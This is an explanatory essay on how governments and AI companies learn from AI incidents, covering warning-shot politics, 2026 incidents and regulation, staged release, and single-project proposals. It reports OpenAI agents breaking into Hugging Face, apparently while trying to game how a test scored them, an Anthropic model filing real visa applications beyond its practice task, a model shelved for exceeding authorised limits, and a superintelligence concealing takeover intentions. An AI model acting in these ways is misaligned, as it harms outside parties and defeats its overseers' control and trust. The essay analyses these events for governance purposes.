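Alexander argues that voters and politicians hate preparing for a disaster but react strongly once a small one has happened, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers that would give no such warning. A superintelligent AI planning to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a warning would be foolish. Criminals with open-weight models, however, would probably start with smaller attacks, and he expects governments to ban the models after the first serious damage.

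Alexander applies this even to biological attacks, arguing that AI will make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt one in between. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone attempts an attack once every two years on average, and that AI takes a year to go from the first level to the second. The chance of a year without any attempt, and so without a warning, is about 61 per cent. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, as Alexander thinks it may, the chance is about 37 per cent, which is still too high to rely on getting a warning.

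A ban after the first disaster would also come too late for models people had already downloaded. It could stop the next release, which might be enough if dangerous abilities grow slowly.

Events since he wrote give mixed support to his political theory. He lists the Hugging Face attack among the shocks that make people react, and several politicians proposed strict laws that autumn. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported at the end of November that US legislation had largely stalled.

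The Economist argues for testing each powerful model and then releasing it in stages, starting with trusted institutions. Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and industry bodies under government supervision would do the technical work. The editorial, which Mint republished, calls a permanent block unworkable because China's best models are only months behind America's and most have open weights. It also warns that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would cause chaos.

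The supervision has to be enforceable, because the American nuclear operators' own inspectors achieved little at the Peach Bottom plant until the government regulator stepped in. Staged release works only for hosted models, because anyone given a model's weights in the first stage could pass them on to everybody else.

### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The failure came to light quickly, but Hugging Face noticed it first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

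Matias and Zhang write that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form found the real website when the copy failed to load. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them, but the public didn't learn of the first ones until about five months after they were submitted. The known incidents are therefore a minimum, and detection looks like the weakest of the six conditions for successful iteration.

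Tracing the cause went better. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scoring them. The investigators could learn this because the agents had left a record that people could read, which future models may not always do.

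People also survived the failure, and OpenAI could stop the agents because it controlled the computers they ran on. This is weak evidence about whether a more capable model would be as easy to stop. American commanders sometimes took a nuclear near miss as proof that their safeguards worked, and an AI company could make the same mistake.

OpenAI bore some of the consequences. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. But Zvi's *AI #195* lists a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the new releases on 19 November, less than eight weeks later. OpenAI may have fixed the fault by then. It was also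 competing with Anthropic, which had just released its own new model and went public that day.

Independent reporting has improved since July. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models act against their makers' intentions, and revealed six more incidents. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that the company has also agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside it. However, OpenAI invited these evaluators, whereas federal steamboat inspectors after 1852 didn't need the owner's invitation.

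### Washington's attempts at control

The US government's clearest use of central control came in mid-June 2026, a month before the attack, when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with added safeguards. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic concluded that it had to block everyone to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic changed the safeguards.

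The episode shows that officials can stop a hosted model quickly and get its maker to change it. But in The Economist's view, the government was making up the rules as it went along, and the company's recent quarrel with the Pentagon raised suspicions of a grudge. Like the steamboat law of 1838, the intervention lacked clear criteria, so other companies could learn little about what would make their own models acceptable.

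In September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its terms. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have independent board members oversee all of this. The accord has no penalties of its own, but a company that breaks its promises could still be sued for deceiving the public or its investors, and courts may come to treat the promises as the normal standard of care.

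On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the Force commissioned a study of the risks and discussed no new laws or rules. As of early December 2026, it has until mid-February to finish.

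The Force has told companies to report incidents at once, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delays. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the reporting system. Companies may report serious breaches under this pressure, but without the confidentiality that NASA offers pilots, they may hesitate to report a near miss that nobody else has noticed.

The government has also done little to build its own expertise. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Defenders of the change say being closer to the president could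 bring the centre more money and attention.

Stronger rules may come from California or Congress. On 18 November California's governor published recommendations for compulsory independent testing, a state power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and they disagree with the industry about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, and suggests a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers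 Warn* (2026)).

Amodei's waiting period would give people some time to find faults in a model before it helped build the next one, but it might not be long enough. A 90-day wait that began in May, when Anthropic's model filed its first visa applications, would have ended in August, before the company disclosed the applications.

The larger disagreement is about whether careful work can make the risk acceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger depends heavily on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part in it. The history of aviation supports Amodei's view that care matters, but aircraft don't hide their faults from their designers, as an advanced AI might.

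### One project for everyone

Some people would go further and let only one project build the most advanced AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that an international body do this and that everyone else be banned from doing so. In November 2024, a US congressional commission recommended an American version modelled on the Manhattan Project, mainly to beat China rather than to make AI safer.

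A single project would not have to rush to beat its competitors, and it could put all its security staff in one place. An international project would first need the American and Chinese governments to agree while their developers are only months apart. The Baruch Plan failed in similar circumstances. A purely American project would avoid that negotiation, but it might lead China to speed up its own work, much as the American bomb led Stalin to speed up the Soviet one.

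Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2024 that merging the Western AI projects would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies can expose one another's failures, as Hugging Face exposed OpenAI's. A monopoly's leaders could hide an accident, as Soviet officials did near Leningrad, or use the AI against their political opponents. Such political abuse could be a greater danger with advanced AI than with earlier weapons, because a leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would need fewer people to obey him.

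Supporters can answer that the project's rules could divide control among several governments. Those governments could store the AI's weights in several countries, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread out its atomic plants, but thieves would then have more places to steal the weights from.
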